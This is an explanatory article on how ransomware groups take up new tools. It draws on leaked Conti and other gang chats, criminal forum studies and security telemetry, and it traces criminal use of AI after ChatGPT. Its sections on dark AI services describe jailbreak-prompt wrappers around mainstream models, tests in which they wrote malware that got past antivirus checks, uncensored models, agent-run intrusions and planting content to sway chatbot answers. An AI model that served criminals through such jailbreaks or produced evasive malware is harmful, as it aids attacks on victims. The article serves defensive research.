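# What leaked criminal group chats reveal about how fast attackers adopt new tools

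## Ransomware groups, their tools and the three kinds of evidence

Ransomware is malicious software that encrypts a victim's files so that an attacker can charge money for the key. Victims paid about $820 million in ransoms in 2025, according to figures from the blockchain analysis firm Chainalysis reported in Infosecurity Magazine's *Ransomware Payments Decline 8% as Attacks Surge 50%*. Europol, the EU's police agency, counted more than 120 ransomware brands active that year in *IOCTA 2026*, its assessment of internet crime.

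Members of ransomware groups do much of their talking on private chat servers, and people have published the contents several times since 2022. The members discuss wages, victims and tools. For example, one person mentions a new program, another tries it, and a manager decides whether it is worth the money. Because the messages are dated, researchers can use them to measure how long criminals take to start using a new tool. Any forecast of how much AI will help attackers depends on this delay, even if the forecaster doesn't state it.

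### How an attack runs

*Ransomware, extortion and the cyber crime ecosystem*, a September 2023 white paper by Britain's National Cyber Security Centre and National Crime Agency, describes the sequence. The prices it gives are now three years old, but more recent cases follow the same sequence.

The first stage is entry. Most attackers do not pick a victim in advance. They scan the internet for devices with known flaws, try common passwords on login pages, send emails that trick staff into opening a malicious file, or buy stolen passwords. According to the NCSC, code that exploits a newly patched flaw is usually widely available on criminal forums less than a week after the patch. That gives a lower bound on how long adoption takes, though it concerns a kind of tool that criminals already know how to use.

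Attackers usually first gain access to one machine or account. In the second stage, they spread through the network until they have administrator powers over all of it. Check Point Research's *DFIR Report* (2026) reconstructs one such intrusion by a customer of The Gentlemen, a ransomware operation that appeared in mid-2025. The investigators could not establish how the attacker got in. By the time of the first reliable evidence, the attacker already controlled the server that manages every account on the network. From that server, the attacker tested which passwords worked on which machines and installed remote-control programs on them. Security software blocked one of these programs, and the attacker continued with others.

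Next the attacker copies data out, favouring storage devices and backup systems. Encryption comes last and runs fast. In the case Check Point Research reconstructed, the attacker used the network's own system for distributing settings to make machines across the company encrypt their files almost simultaneously.

Some groups now skip encryption and only threaten to publish the data they have stolen. Europol says the emphasis has shifted because many companies can restore encrypted files from backups and fear publication more. It is less clear whether the new method pays well. Coveware's *The Silent Ransom Group Leak Shows Why Paying for Silence Fails* (2026), a report from a firm that helps victims respond, put the median payment in the third quarter of 2026 at $400,000, but nearly 80% of incidents ended with no payment.

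The group and the victim negotiate over a private chat, sometimes with a professional negotiator on the victim's side. Check Point Research's *Thus Spoke…The Gentlemen* (2026) describes a case from The Gentlemen's leaked files in which the group first demanded $250,000 and received $190,000. Victims pay in cryptocurrency. In the last stage, specialist services launder the payment by splitting it into small transactions and passing them through several exchanges, some of which knowingly help. By 2026 criminals were also using privacy-focused coins and offshore exchanges, according to The Brussels Times' *Europol warns AI, encryption are reshaping cybercrime's dark web economy*.

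### Who does the work and who gets the money

Few groups do all of this themselves. The usual arrangement is ransomware-as-a-service, in which a core team supplies the encryption software and support, and runs the servers and payments. Attackers called affiliates use the software to carry out the attacks and keep most of each ransom. Many affiliates buy access to a network from an access broker, a criminal who breaks into networks or collects passwords and sells the access to others.

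| Stage | Who does it | How they earn |
|---|---|---|
| Entry | Access broker, or the affiliate | The broker charges a fixed price, often thousands of dollars per network |
| Spreading, stealing data | Affiliate | Share of the ransom |
| Encryption | Affiliate, with the core team's software | The core team keeps a cut |
| Negotiation | Usually the affiliate | Same split |
| Laundering | Outside exchanges and mixing services | Fees |

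Access brokers received at least $14 million in 2025, according to Chainalysis figures that BeInCrypto reported. That is under 2% of the year's ransoms, but the comparison makes buying access look slightly more profitable than it is, since many affiliates break in without a broker.

The core team's share of ransoms has varied a good deal. *Money Over Morals* (Gray, Cable and colleagues, 2023) traced payments to Conti, one of the largest groups of 2020 to 2022. It found 17 payment addresses that sent the money straight on to two wallets in fixed proportions, and in nine of them Conti kept 20%. But the NCSC describes Conti as a mostly in-house operation that paid salaries plus commission and kept the majority of the profits. Both accounts may be right, because another 15 addresses checked in the paper showed no split, which would fit a salaried operation. Since then, affiliates have benefited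 from competition between brands. Europol reports that Qilin, a dominant brand in 2025, leaves them 80–85% of each ransom. The Gentlemen advertised 90%, which several affiliates often divide among themselves.

Affiliates are contractors and are not always loyal to the operator. *Ransomware Affiliate Double-Crosses Operator to Steal Victim Funds* (Muncaster, October 2026) describes an affiliate of The Gentlemen who ran a parallel leak site while extorting two dozen victims. A claim that a "group" has adopted a tool may therefore mean that the core team built it into the service for every affiliate, or only that one affiliate tried it alone. Europol distinguishes public programmes, which admit almost anyone, from semi-closed ones, which recruit selectively, and closed groups, which do everything themselves. Closed groups rarely appear in leaked data.

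### The tools

Remote-control software lets a person operate a computer from somewhere else. Criminals have their own versions, but they also use the same commercial products as IT departments, sometimes on a free trial, so defenders cannot simply ban those products. Password collectors, or stealers, are malicious programs that copy saved logins and other details from an infected machine. In 2023 a subscription to a stealer cost from hundreds to thousands of dollars a month, and a single stolen login typically cost under $100.

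Endpoint detection software runs on a company's computers to spot and block attacks. Attackers test their programs against it before using them, and they build or buy tools that disable it. These tools are valuable enough for a core team to use as a reward. The Gentlemen, for example, give theirs to verified partners, according to Check Point Research.

Criminals can also ask an AI chatbot, a program that answers in ordinary language, for help with writing, translation or code. The big AI companies train their models to refuse criminal requests, which has created a market for ways round the refusals. A dark AI service is a chatbot sold to criminals as free of safety limits, and is often a mainstream model under another name. Help Net Security's *AI is becoming part of everyday criminal workflows* describes a study that found short-lived services of this kind and buyers who argued about their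 quality.

An uncensored model is an AI model whose trained refusals have been removed and whose weights (the numbers it learned in training) can be downloaded, so users can run it on a private machine. The security firm ReliaQuest saw forum users moving towards these models because they are private and predictable, even though they perform less well than the best commercial ones.

An AI agent is an AI model that uses software tools to take a series of actions with little human direction. A chatbot can explain how to search a file server, whereas an agent with the right access can carry out the search. Europol still called agentic AI "a developing driver for crime" in its 2026 assessment.

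### Five stages of adoption

"Adoption" can mean anything from one message asking about a tool to daily use by a whole organisation, so it helps to divide it into five stages: first mention, trial, purchase or in-house building, routine use, and visible effect on results.

In an invented case, a program that sorts stolen documents and picks out the insurance policies goes on sale on 1 March. The first mention comes on 20 March, when a member of a ransomware group posts a link to it and asks whether it works. In April a colleague runs a trial on files from an old victim and complains that the program misses scanned pages. On 10 June the manager buys a subscription for $300 a month, after the group's programmer admits that writing their own would take until autumn. By October the program is in routine use, with every new batch of files going through it and nobody mentioning it unless it breaks.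 Over the winter the tool has a visible effect on results, cutting the time between a theft and the first demand from nine days to four.

The adoption lag is the time between a tool becoming available and a group reaching a given stage of adoption, so it depends on which stage is measured. Here it is 19 days to first mention and seven months to routine use.

A group can stop at any stage, and the last one is the hardest to establish. In 2025 the number of ransomware victims rose by 50% while total payments fell by 8%, so a tool that helped attackers break into more companies might increase the number of victims without increasing total payments. A better result is also different from uplift, which is how much more an attacker achieves with a tool than without it, given the same money, time and skill. The imaginary group may have got faster because it hired two more people.

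### Three kinds of evidence

Leaked chats show decisions inside one group. The Conti leak holds 168,624 messages from one server and 88,110 from another. Logs from Black Basta, a later group that included several people from Conti, show members handing out tasks, testing and debugging, according to The Record, a cybersecurity news site. Outsiders would not otherwise learn why a manager rejected a tool or what price he thought was too high. But the chats can mislead, because members boast and daydream in them and the person who publishes them may have a grudge.

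Forums record discussions among many people who mostly do not work together. The main study of AI on forums is *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* by Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026). The team searched CrimeBB, an archive of more than 100 million posts from underground sites, with machine-learning tools and by reading samples by hand, according to the University of Edinburgh's *AI fails to make inroads with cybercriminals*. Forums are good for breadth and for finding first mentions of a tool, but they are weaker evidence that people use it, because a person who praises a tool may be selling it, and an established group with its own chat server has little reason to discuss its methods in front of strangers.

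Telemetry is data that a company collects from its own products, customers or investigations. It shows use that the company detected, which is firmer evidence than talk. An AI company can see what its customers ask its models to do, and an incident response team can see which programs ran on a victim's machines. But Coveware counts only the cases it worked on, and Check Point Research followed its attacker from machine to machine but did not learn how the break-in began. AI companies also have no record of what criminals do with uncensored models on their own computers.

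A newer source is the most similar to the leaked chats. In October 2026 the security firm SOCRadar published *INC and The Gentlemen Ransomware*, a report on servers that affiliates of those two brands had left open to the internet. The servers held the affiliates' exchanges with AI models. Like the leaked chats, these are the attackers' own records, but they show people instructing software rather than colleagues arguing about whether to buy it.

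### The main leaks and what period each covers

The leak window is the period that a set of leaked messages covers, which is earlier than the date of the leak.

- **Conti.** On 27 February 2022, days after Russia invaded Ukraine, a Twitter account began posting links to the group's files. The leak window runs from 21 June 2020 to 26 February 2022, by the tally of Gray and colleagues.
- **Black Basta.** The logs appeared on 11 February 2025 and run from 18 September 2023 to 28 September 2024, according to Communications of the ACM's *Internal Chat Logs of Ransomware Group Leaked*.
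- **LockBit.** On 7 May 2025 a hacker defaced the website where LockBit's affiliates managed their attacks and posted its database, which Forescout dates from 18 December 2024 to 29 April 2025. The chats in it are negotiations with victims, 4,423 messages across 208 of them by the count in Cisco Talos' *Xoxo to Prague*, so they contain little about how members chose their tools.
- **The Gentlemen.** The administrator acknowledged a leak on 4 May 2026. KELA's *Inside The Gentlemen Leak* (2026) gives the window as 7 November 2025 to 30 April 2026, and Ransom-ISAC's *The Gentlemen Ransomware Group* (2026) counts 3,366 messages.
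- **Silent Ransom Group.** An unidentified source posted the archive in early October 2026. It covers August 2025 to September 2026, according to Martin (2026), in *Leaked chats show Russian extortion gang sending ‘agents’ into US law firms*.
- **The exposed servers.** SOCRadar reported these on 20 October 2026. There were seven, with 8,257 AI messages and 46 builds of encryption software, as Ahmed (2026), in *INC and The Gentlemen Ransomware Affiliates Expose 8,257 AI Messages*, reports. The affiliates had a person approve the AI's work and targeted an estimated 62 organisations, according to The Hacker News' *Exposed Infrastructure Reveals How Ransomware Affiliates Used AI Agents to Execute Intrusions* (2026).

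The leaked chats have two long gaps. They don't cover the period between late February 2022 and mid-September 2023, so they cannot show how any group first reacted to ChatGPT, which came out in November 2022. From October 2024 to July 2025, they include no internal conversations, only LockBit's negotiations with its victims. Evidence for those months has to come from forums and telemetry.

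## Conti, 2020–2022: how a large group tested, bought and built tools before chatbots

On 25 February 2022, the day after Russia invaded Ukraine, Conti published a statement of full support for the Russian government and threatened anyone who attacked Russia online. The group softened the wording a few hours later. By then, according to Check Point Research's *Leaks of Conti Ransomware Group* (2022), the first version had angered a person with access to the group's chats, who later leaked them. Krebs on Security (2022), the blog of the journalist Brian Krebs, describes the leaker as a Ukrainian security researcher. Rapid7's *Conti Ransomware Group Internal Chats Leaked Over Russia-Ukraine Conflict* (2022), written in the first days after the leak, suggests a senior member or several disgruntled affiliates.

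The first archive, posted on 27 February, held 60,694 messages going back to January 2021, by the count in ReliaQuest's *Five things we learned from the Conti chat logs*. Over the next few days the leaker added the chats from 2020, the logs of a second server, internal documents and source code. On 2 March the leaker posted newly written messages, and so still had access while members were wiping their machines and moving to other channels.

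Most of the studies rely on Jabber, a messaging system on which members usually wrote to each other one to one. Gray and colleagues read all the Jabber messages and labelled every Bitcoin address in them, using the ten messages before and after each one to work out what the payment was for. They found no internal inconsistencies, and the addresses fitted what researchers already knew of Conti's ransoms. A second server, Rocket.Chat, hosted group rooms for the people breaking into networks. KELA's *Analysis of leaked Conti's internal data* (2022) notes that most technical conversation moved there towards 2021. *Multi-Scale Temporal Structure of the Conti Ransomware Communication Network* (Cornell, Roughan and colleagues, 2026) uses a copy of the Jabber logs that runs to 2 March 2022 but has no messages between 16 November 2020 and 29 January 2021.

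These gaps make it harder to date the group's use of a tool. If two managers discuss a purchase on Jabber and never return to it, they may have dropped it or continued in a room or an encrypted chat that few analysts have read. The record also comes mostly from managers. ReliaQuest found that the top 10% of users sent 80% of the messages in the first archive, and Cornell and colleagues found that occasional participants appeared throughout each phase of the group's life, so a short sample would miss many of them. The chats therefore show decisions to buy something better than what a junior tester did with it afterwards.

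Talk about tools is also scattered. In *Conti Inc*, Ruellan, Paquet-Clouston and Garcia (2023) used machine learning to sort the chats by topic. They found that only 4% of members had specialised discussions and the other 96% were all-rounders.

### Coders, testers and crypters

Conti's coders wrote the malware and the control panels and servers around it. Testers ran each new version against security products. If a product detected it, a worker called a crypter rewrote the code so that it looked different to security software but still did the same thing.

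Bentley, the manager in charge of testing and disguise, told a worker called Idgo to collect files from the coder, launch and check them, send them to the crypter, test the disguised version, report any faults, and then hand the finished program to the partner who would use it. Bentley said Microsoft updated the antivirus built into Windows about every four hours, so the testers had to repeat their checks as often. He called the work "not difficult, but monotonous". In September 2020 Stern, the group's leader, asked for three or four more testers at $1,200 a month.

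Mango, the manager who handled many of the group's purchases, once sent Stern a breakdown of his own teams, which Gray and colleagues reproduce.

| Team | People | Monthly pay | Average per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main team | 52 | $97,447 | $1,874 |
| Reverse engineering | 16 | $23,347 | $1,459 |
| Research | 6 | $12,500 | $2,083 |
| Open-source intelligence | 4 | $9,000 | $2,250 |
| New team | 3 | $4,000 | $1,333 |

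Reverse engineers take apart existing software to see how it works, and the intelligence team researched victims from public sources. The total, $146,294, covers only part of Conti. KELA gives a July 2021 salary budget of $164,800 for more than 100 people, which the data-security firm Varonis breaks down into five teams. Recruiting was difficult at these wages. Mango reported that month that forum users were accusing the group of hiring "galley slaves" at $2,000, and that he had told them good coders earned $5,000 to $10,000.

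It is harder to say how much Conti spent on software. Gray and colleagues traced $21.9 million to addresses that members gave for salaries and $3.8 million to addresses for reimbursements, which covered tools and services. But 20 months of the July 2021 payroll would come to about $3.3 million, so the salary addresses probably received other money too, or the payroll leaves out many people. The reimbursement addresses may also have received other money, so the two totals cannot give a reliable ratio of wages to tools. For security products alone, Krebs on Security puts the budget at several thousand dollars a month, a few per cent of the payroll.

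Conti was already paying to automate parts of the work. One member had a script that looked up victims' revenue and staff numbers. Recruiters bought software that gave them unauthorised access to the CVs on a job site. In March 2021 Professor, a senior manager, had the task of building a program to pull contacts out of stolen files, and Mango suggested that it also remove duplicates and check which email addresses worked. Members shared templates for fraudulent emails with interchangeable phrases, so that software could produce many versions of one message.

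Conti still needed people to phone victims and pressure them. According to the security firm Trellix, these callers needed good spoken English and earned $450 to $500 a month plus bonuses. Chatbots later became a possible alternative for several of these jobs, so these wages are roughly the cost that an AI tool had to beat.

### Buying the defenders' software

A tester can check a program against Windows' own antivirus for free, but the endpoint detection software that large companies use is harder to get because its makers do not knowingly sell to ransomware groups. Conti's members tried to arrange demonstrations with two of these companies, Sophos and VMware, the maker of Carbon Black.

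According to Trellix, Stern told a manager in March 2021 that he needed Carbon Black. In April Mango asked Professor whether 60,000, in a currency he didn't name, was a lot to pay. Half would buy the software for 250 computers, and half would go to the firm that placed the order. A week later he seems to have closed a deal through a company in France. The software cost €14,800, plus 20% for converting bitcoin and the agreed 30,000 for the intermediary. Counting the 30,000 as euros, Conti paid nearly €48,000, less than a third of it for the software.

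Carbon Black then went unused. In July, Mango asked Stern why they weren't doing anything with it. Stern replied that Ryuk, an older ransomware brand whose people overlapped with Conti's, had originally needed it and for some reason no longer did.

Forescout's *Analysis of Conti Leaks* (2022), written by Russian-speaking researchers who read the original messages, says the Carbon Black purchase took three months and considerable effort. Trellix's dates suggest a month or two between Stern's request and the deal, though there may have been earlier approaches. Either way, the group reached purchase, the third stage of adoption, within about three months, but it was still not using the product routinely four months after the request. Meanwhile, it continued testing with its other products. Check Point Research supposes that Conti normally bought through a third party at a premium, but Carbon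 Black is the only case for which the analysts give a full price.

Conti also wanted this kind of software for its ordinary purpose. On 8 August 2021 a manager called Reshaev told a subordinate to install endpoint detection software on every administrator's computer and to check each week what the administrators were doing.

### Attack software and business databases

Cobalt Strike is a commercial program that security consultants use to imitate intruders. Criminals use it for real intrusions, many with stolen copies because the maker sells only to vetted customers. Krebs on Security reports that Conti spent months and $60,000 getting a valid licence, including $30,000 for a legitimate company that secretly bought it on the group's behalf.

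This may be the Carbon Black deal under another name. Mango put the same sums to Professor in April 2021, and both Trellix and Varonis connect the intermediary's 30,000 with Carbon Black. A price for 250 computers also makes more sense for software that a company installs on every machine. Conti could have made two purchases on identical terms, but it is safer not to count the $60,000 licence as a separate case. Conti certainly used Cobalt Strike, though what it paid is uncertain. KELA lists Cobalt Strike among the tools that the chats confirm, and a disgruntled affiliate published addresses of the group's Cobalt Strike servers in August 2021.

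Paid business databases were much simpler to buy. Sales teams use services such as ZoomInfo to look up a company's revenue, staff and managers, and Conti used them to decide how much to demand. In an undated message, Mango told Stern that he had found a way to buy a ZoomInfo account for 2,000 to help Buza research pricing. In October 2021, a junior member told Bentley that the group urgently needed subscriptions to ZoomInfo and a similar service, Crunchbase, because they showed earnings, insurance and the names of board members.

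By 12 December two members were setting a demand of $800,000 for a heating and ventilation supplier, based on its revenue, which ZoomInfo listed as about $19 million. Eight days later the victim agreed to pay $500,000. Trellix identified most of its 103 potential Conti victims from ZoomInfo links in the chats.

The group seems to have gone from an urgent request to ordinary use in about two months, or less if the October message was about extra accounts for a tool it already had. The subscription was cheap, and anyone could use the tool on the first day.

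### An unpublished exploit and a scanner

In June 2021 Mango relayed an offer of an exploit for a Windows flaw that Microsoft did not yet know about. The exploit would give an attacker already on a machine fuller control of it, and the price was "60k", according to BushidoToken's *Lessons from the Conti Leaks* (2022). If that meant dollars, it was more than a third of the next month's payroll. Varonis could not determine what became of the offer, and Forescout says only that members may have bought such exploits from outsiders. The case can therefore be traced only to its first mention, so we know the asking price of a scarce tool but not whether Conti thought it worth paying.

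In October 2020 researchers announced a critical flaw in SonicWall devices, which staff use to connect to their company's network from outside. Some 800,000 devices were reported vulnerable. In February 2021 Stern asked all his contacts who could work out the vulnerability in SonicWall and write a working scanner, a program that searches the internet for devices with a particular flaw. A member called Ghost asked whether he meant the October flaw. In mid-April Mango told Stern that there were several ways to buy the devices, and the group later obtained new and refurbished ones to study. In June a coder called Subzero told Stern that he had "figured out the SonicWall".

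If Ghost guessed right, the first recorded request came four months after the announcement, and the group had a usable understanding of the flaw after eight. The Jabber logs are missing for ten weeks of that period, so someone may have raised the flaw earlier. Forescout calls the October flaw only the "most likely" target, and the delay was shorter if Stern had a newer one in mind. None of the analyses shows the scanner in use. Varonis mentions attacks on SonicWall devices in January 2022, but nobody has attributed them to Conti.

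Conti was quicker when outsiders had done the difficult part. In August 2021 a member shared a manual for a newly disclosed attack on Windows' login system, which BushidoToken cites as an example of the group quickly taking up new techniques. Members usually knew about new flaws because they shared articles about them and watched the sites that announce them. On 7 July 2021 Stern ordered a reverse engineer to start studying the test version of Windows 11. "Win11 is coming out soon, we should be ready," he wrote. For the adoption lag, this counts as a first mention before general release.

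### Copied code, side projects and unpaid bills

Conti often built tools by copying existing ones. In June 2020 a coder paid for access to a hacker forum and studied how a rival's loader worked. A loader is a small program that brings in the rest of an attacker's malware. On 9 July 2020 Stern told Buza, who ran the coders, to find samples of the Maze and Ryuk ransomware online and have a coder use them to build the group's own ransomware. Conti also bought a different loader and paid again each time that loader needed a new disguise.

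Reusing code, which software firms generally consider good practice, saved Conti time but sometimes caused trouble. A Conti coder called Baget developed a second ransomware program, Diavol, as a side project. Its developers reused part of TrickBot, the malware that Conti relied on to get into companies. Trellix reports that Professor was furious on 19 August 2021 because the reused code had let security researchers link Diavol to the TrickBot team, a connection the group wanted to hide. Forescout describes Stern as very angry about the same mistake.

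Other projects came to little. At the end of May 2021 Stern had Mango ask whether any criminal forums were for sale. The owners of one laughed at the offer, and Mango thought the ones on the market were rubbish, so he proposed building a new one. By July a designer had drawn dark green and dark blue versions, and Stern approved the green. Mango later suggested a name and an angry Russian doll for the logo. The published accounts of the chats don't mention the forum opening. In June Stern also wanted to start a cryptocurrency but did not know whom to work with, and Rapid7 found no evidence that anything came of it.

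Small unpaid bills did the group more damage. On 23 September 2020 a junior member called Carter admitted that he had forgotten to pay for a web address and that the group had probably lost the infected computers it controlled through that address. On 1 March 2021, the same month Stern asked for Carbon Black, the fund for servers, subscriptions and antivirus licences was $1,240 short. In November Carter asked for $960. Krebs on Security found that such messages appeared several times a week, and called the group "highly effective" and "remarkably inefficient".

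### The 2021 leak of the training manual

On 5 August 2021 an affiliate using the name m1Geelka posted Conti's training materials on a Russian-language forum. ITPro's *Resentful hacker exposes Conti ransomware gang’s tools* describes a 113-megabyte archive of tools and instructions. KELA says the affiliate was upset because Conti had promised $1,500 a month and was slow to pay, while ReliaQuest says the affiliate complained that recruits got too small a share of the ransoms. Another user posted roughly 27 gigabytes of training videos and tools.

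Conti used its manual to turn one person's skill into routine use. A tool that only a senior hacker understands is still at the trial stage for everyone else, and written steps let a new recruit on a modest wage use it. The Rocket.Chat logs include a channel with 16 such procedures, from scouting a network to copying out its data, and some match the 2021 leak. But a manual is easy to steal and works equally well for anyone who has it, and later groups did study earlier groups' leaks.

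Reshaev gave his order to watch the administrators three days after m1Geelka's post. The chats that analysts have published do not show whether the post prompted the order.

### What slowed Conti down

Until early 2022, lack of money was the least of Conti's obstacles to adopting tools. Gray and colleagues traced $77.9 million of income to the group, more than twice the expenses they could identify, though they regard their figures as incomplete. Conti could pay three times the price of a product and then leave it unused. It kept running out of petty cash because it was badly organised. In January and February 2022, however, members had trouble getting their salaries, and a few days before the leak someone told everyone on Rocket.Chat to take a break of two to three months.

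Distrust slowed the group in two ways, though the second is harder to measure. First, legitimate sellers would not deal with it, so getting Carbon Black took weeks of searching and a large fee to a company willing to act as a front. Second, the group kept secrets from its own people. Recruiters hid candidates' identities from hiring managers, and some staff did not know what they were working on. A programmer called Zulas had probably written the server side of TrickBot, but his manager told him it was for analysing advertisements. Staff who did not know the real purpose of their work could hardly suggest better tools for it. When a colleague complained of being watched, a manager known as Tramp asked how he could trust newcomers "1,000%" with so much money involved.

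Once a tool was within reach, skilled staff and managers' attention seem to have mattered most. Stern had to ask all his contacts who could write the scanner. He wanted 100 more coders in May 2021, but low-level workers burned out and left, and the group sometimes fired many people after a security breach. Managers' attention was also scarce. Stern approved most of the larger projects himself and could be absent for days, and Mango discovered that the Carbon Black purchase was pointless only when he asked. ZoomInfo needed neither a specialist nor much of Stern's time, and it is the only purchase in the chats that clearly went into routine use.

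With an uncensored AI model, the part of the delay that came from sellers' refusals would mostly disappear, because anyone can download one without a French intermediary. The part that came from busy managers and a shortage of skilled people would remain, unless the model did some of the skilled work.

### How far Conti stands for other groups

Conti was far from typical. Chainalysis put its 2021 revenue at $180 million or more, in a year when all ransomware payments came to somewhat over $600 million. The Nightly's *Conti leaks* describes the work of four Australian criminologists, who concluded that Conti was organised like an ordinary hierarchical company. Few groups could keep testers on call around the clock, give a manager the job of finding front companies or consider buying a 60,000 exploit. Conti is therefore near the top of the range of what ransomware groups could afford before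 chatbots.

It is less clear how a group's size affects its speed. A smaller group has fewer people to try things, but also fewer layers between trying something and using it. An affiliate can buy a subscription and use it the same day without asking anyone. The chats from 2020 may be a better guide to ordinary groups than those from 2021. KELA thinks the Jabber server first belonged to a gang of attackers who used several ransomware brands and only later became Conti, and some of them were still running their own operations in 2021 and 2022. Stern's explanation for the unused Carbon Black licence, that another team had wanted it, makes more sense if "Conti" was several groups sharing a chat server and a paymaster.

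## Criminal forums after ChatGPT, 2022–2026

ChatGPT's release on 30 November 2022 falls in a gap in the leaked chats, so forums are the best record of how criminals first reacted to it. Conti had needed front companies to buy some of its software, but chatbots for criminals were easy to find because their sellers advertised them openly.

*Malla* (Lin, Liao and colleagues, 2024) draws on 13,353 listings from nine criminal forums and marketplaces. The listings end in October 2023, so the study is now mainly useful as history. The first advertisement for a dark AI service in the data appeared on 12 April 2023, 19 weeks after ChatGPT's release. The number of such listings rose from two to 12 during July and August.

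WormGPT, the most famous of these services, was developed by a 23-year-old Portuguese programmer. The developer advertised it on HackForums, an English-language forum popular with beginners, as an alternative to ChatGPT that would help with illegal work. The security firm SlashNext had it write a fraudulent email about an invoice and called the results "unsettling". Some commentators feared that such services would let criminals produce malware that kept changing its form.

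The developer made more modest claims when he spoke to Krebs on Security (2023) that August. He said the service ran on GPT-J 6B, a small model that anyone could download, and had "no difference from any other uncensored AI". He had also started to block requests about ransomware and financial crime. Later that month he closed the project and blamed press attention. Sophos' *Cybercriminals can’t agree on GPTs*, a November 2023 review of four forums, quotes his closing post, in which he admitted that anyone could do as well with a well-known trick on ChatGPT.

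### What the buyers got

Sources give different prices for WormGPT. Lin and colleagues list it at €109 a month. Information Security Buzz gives €60 to €100 a month, €550 a year and up to €5,000 for a private set-up. The last two figures would explain the range of €500 to €5,000 that Krebs on Security reports.

Lin and colleagues traced $28,325 to two cryptocurrency addresses that WormGPT used between 20 July and 12 September 2023. Conti had spent more than that on a single security product it never used. The money arrived in 84 payments, although the developer claimed about 200 paying customers. He may have exaggerated, or some customers may have paid earlier or through other addresses. Payments continued for weeks after he announced that WormGPT was closing. The researchers paid for WormGPT, FraudGPT and BLACKHATGPT but never received access to any of them.

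They did obtain nine other services, buying seven and getting two as free samples. Several relied on jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get a model to break its maker's rules.

| Service | Price in 2023 | What it ran on | March 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeGPT | 10 forum tokens | Jailbreak prompts | Working |
| MakerGPT | 10 forum tokens | Jailbreak prompts | Working |
| XXXGPT | $90 a month | OpenAI's GPT-3.5 | Working |
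| FreedomGPT | $10 per 100 messages | Probably an uncensored version of Meta's Llama 2 | Working |
| Evil-GPT | $10 | OpenAI's Davinci-003 | Stopped |
| WolfGPT | $150 | OpenAI's Davinci-002 | Stopped |
| DarkGPT | $0.78 per 50 messages | Davinci-003, according to its chat page | Stopped |
| BadGPT | $120 a month | OpenAI's GPT-3.5 | Site closed |
| EscapeGPT | $64.98 a month | Probably GPT-3.5 | Site closed |

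At least four of the nine services, and probably six, passed customers' requests to OpenAI, so buyers who were paying to avoid OpenAI's rules still depended on the company. When OpenAI retired its Davinci models on 4 January 2024, WolfGPT, Evil-GPT and DarkGPT stopped working.

Some of the services were useful. Lin and colleagues put 31 malicious requests to each of the nine. DarkGPT and EscapeGPT did well at writing malicious code that compiled and got past VirusTotal, a site that checks files against many antivirus products. WolfGPT wrote readable fraudulent emails that got past a spam filter. But buyers could have got much the same results from the underlying models, and Sophos found forum users asking whether XXXGPT was anything more than a prompt.

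The WormGPT name stayed in use after the original product ended. SOCRadar describes two later services that also ran on legitimate companies' models with a jailbreak prompt, and two public websites that sell subscriptions under the name but have no verifiable link to the developer. Information Security Buzz, citing research by the security firm Cato, describes the newer variants as fully functional. Both accounts can be true, since a resold mainstream model can work well.

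### How researchers studied forum talk

Lin and colleagues looked at what was on sale. Two later teams looked at whether forum members found AI useful.

Hughes, Collier and Thomas first published the larger study in March 2026 and later extended it. They searched the CrimeBB archive for words such as "GPT", "Claude", "prompt" and "vibe coding" (describing a program to an AI model and letting it write the code). The search returned 808,526 threads. After dropping those that began before November 2022, they had 97,895, running to 10 December 2025.

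Software then grouped the threads into 122 topics by similarity of wording, and the team picked out 11 that concerned AI. For close reading, they chose 300 threads at random, 300 spread across the topics, and 2,603 that a small AI model had marked as being about vibe coding. Two researchers read these 3,203 threads and grouped their findings into themes. One of them also read more than 20,000 other discussions and spent about five hours on the forum sites as members see them. This ethnographic work was meant to capture what the communities value as well as what they do.

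The close reading is more reliable than the automated counts. In a test on boards known to be about AI, the topic software failed to assign 43.7% of the threads to any topic. The AI model chose relevant threads about 80% of the time but almost always mislabeled them. Coding also appeared far more common in the threads it selected than in the random sample, so a study that relied on the model alone would have been misleading.

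For *What hackers talk about when they talk about AI*, Dupont, Whelan and Paquette (2026) worked with Flare Systems, a company that monitors criminal forums. They asked its search tool how people discussed AI and its malicious uses between January and July 2025. They reviewed summaries of the 12,707 threads it returned and kept 163, which contained 2,264 messages by 1,661 people on 21 forums. They left out threads about sexual images, automated cryptocurrency trading and long lists of free tools.

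Their sample is small, but it includes more expert users. Nearly half the threads came from XSS and Exploit, two Russian-language forums that professionals use. The team rated 39.9% of the conversations as low in technical skill, 28.2% as medium and 31.9% as high.

### Spam, bots and fake images

Hughes and colleagues describe two extreme possibilities. In the first, which they call the Stand-Alone Complex after a Japanese science-fiction series, AI agents do most of the work of a criminal business, and one person can run what used to take a gang. In the second, "vibercrime", skilled coders work somewhat faster and more beginners appear with badly made tools, but the businesses stay much the same. The researchers also list likely paths between the two, including better fraud scripts, easier administration, help for skilled intruders and attacks on companies' own AI systems.

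The findings were closer to vibercrime. Forum members mainly used AI in schemes that made very little money per attempt and so needed huge volume. Some filled websites with AI-written articles to earn advertising revenue. One suggested copying the details of local doctors from online directories and having a model turn them into sentences, so that search engines would not treat the pages as empty. Others sold AI-written e-books. These small schemes typically earned a few hundred dollars a week.

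AI also hurt these businesses, because Google's AI summaries took away visitors. Members responded by producing even more pages. A few tried to get chatbots to recommend their products by planting mentions on sites that the chatbots draw on. One said he owned more than 30% of the sources a chatbot used on one narrow subject, but this had brought him no extra traffic yet.

Romance fraud followed a similar pattern. Some fraudsters used models to answer victims' messages, though others said a complicated question soon exposed the model. Several complained that they had fewer victims because lonely people were now talking to chatbots directly.

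Bot operators had more success with AI. They already knew how to vary wording and timing to hide automation from platforms, and AI helped them do this better. According to the University of Edinburgh, the most successful uses of AI in the study were hiding these patterns and running social media bots for harassment and fraud.

Members also sold fake nude images of real women. In 2023 one seller charged $1 for a picture and $75 for 90. Hughes and colleagues suggest tracking such prices as a test of safeguards, since few people would pay for an image if a mainstream model would make it on request. Nobody seems to have tracked these prices over time yet.

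### Coding help went mostly to people who could already code

Forum members liked AI for ordinary programming. In 2024 one said he had tried ten scripts that did not do what he wanted, then got a working one from ChatGPT on the first attempt. But others said that a user had to understand code to find and fix the model's mistakes. Beginners still got more from ready-made scripts, which were cheap or free. Hughes and colleagues found no credible account of a model finding a new vulnerability, and no serious malware for sale that had an AI component.

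Dupont and colleagues found the same division between fraud and technical work. Members had inventive ideas for fraud, including chatbots to rehearse a deception with, assistants to prompt call-centre staff in real time, and agents to negotiate with ransomware victims unsupervised. They were much more doubtful about using AI for malware. One experienced poster wrote that good malware still needed advanced knowledge, then wondered whether he was just trying to protect his job.

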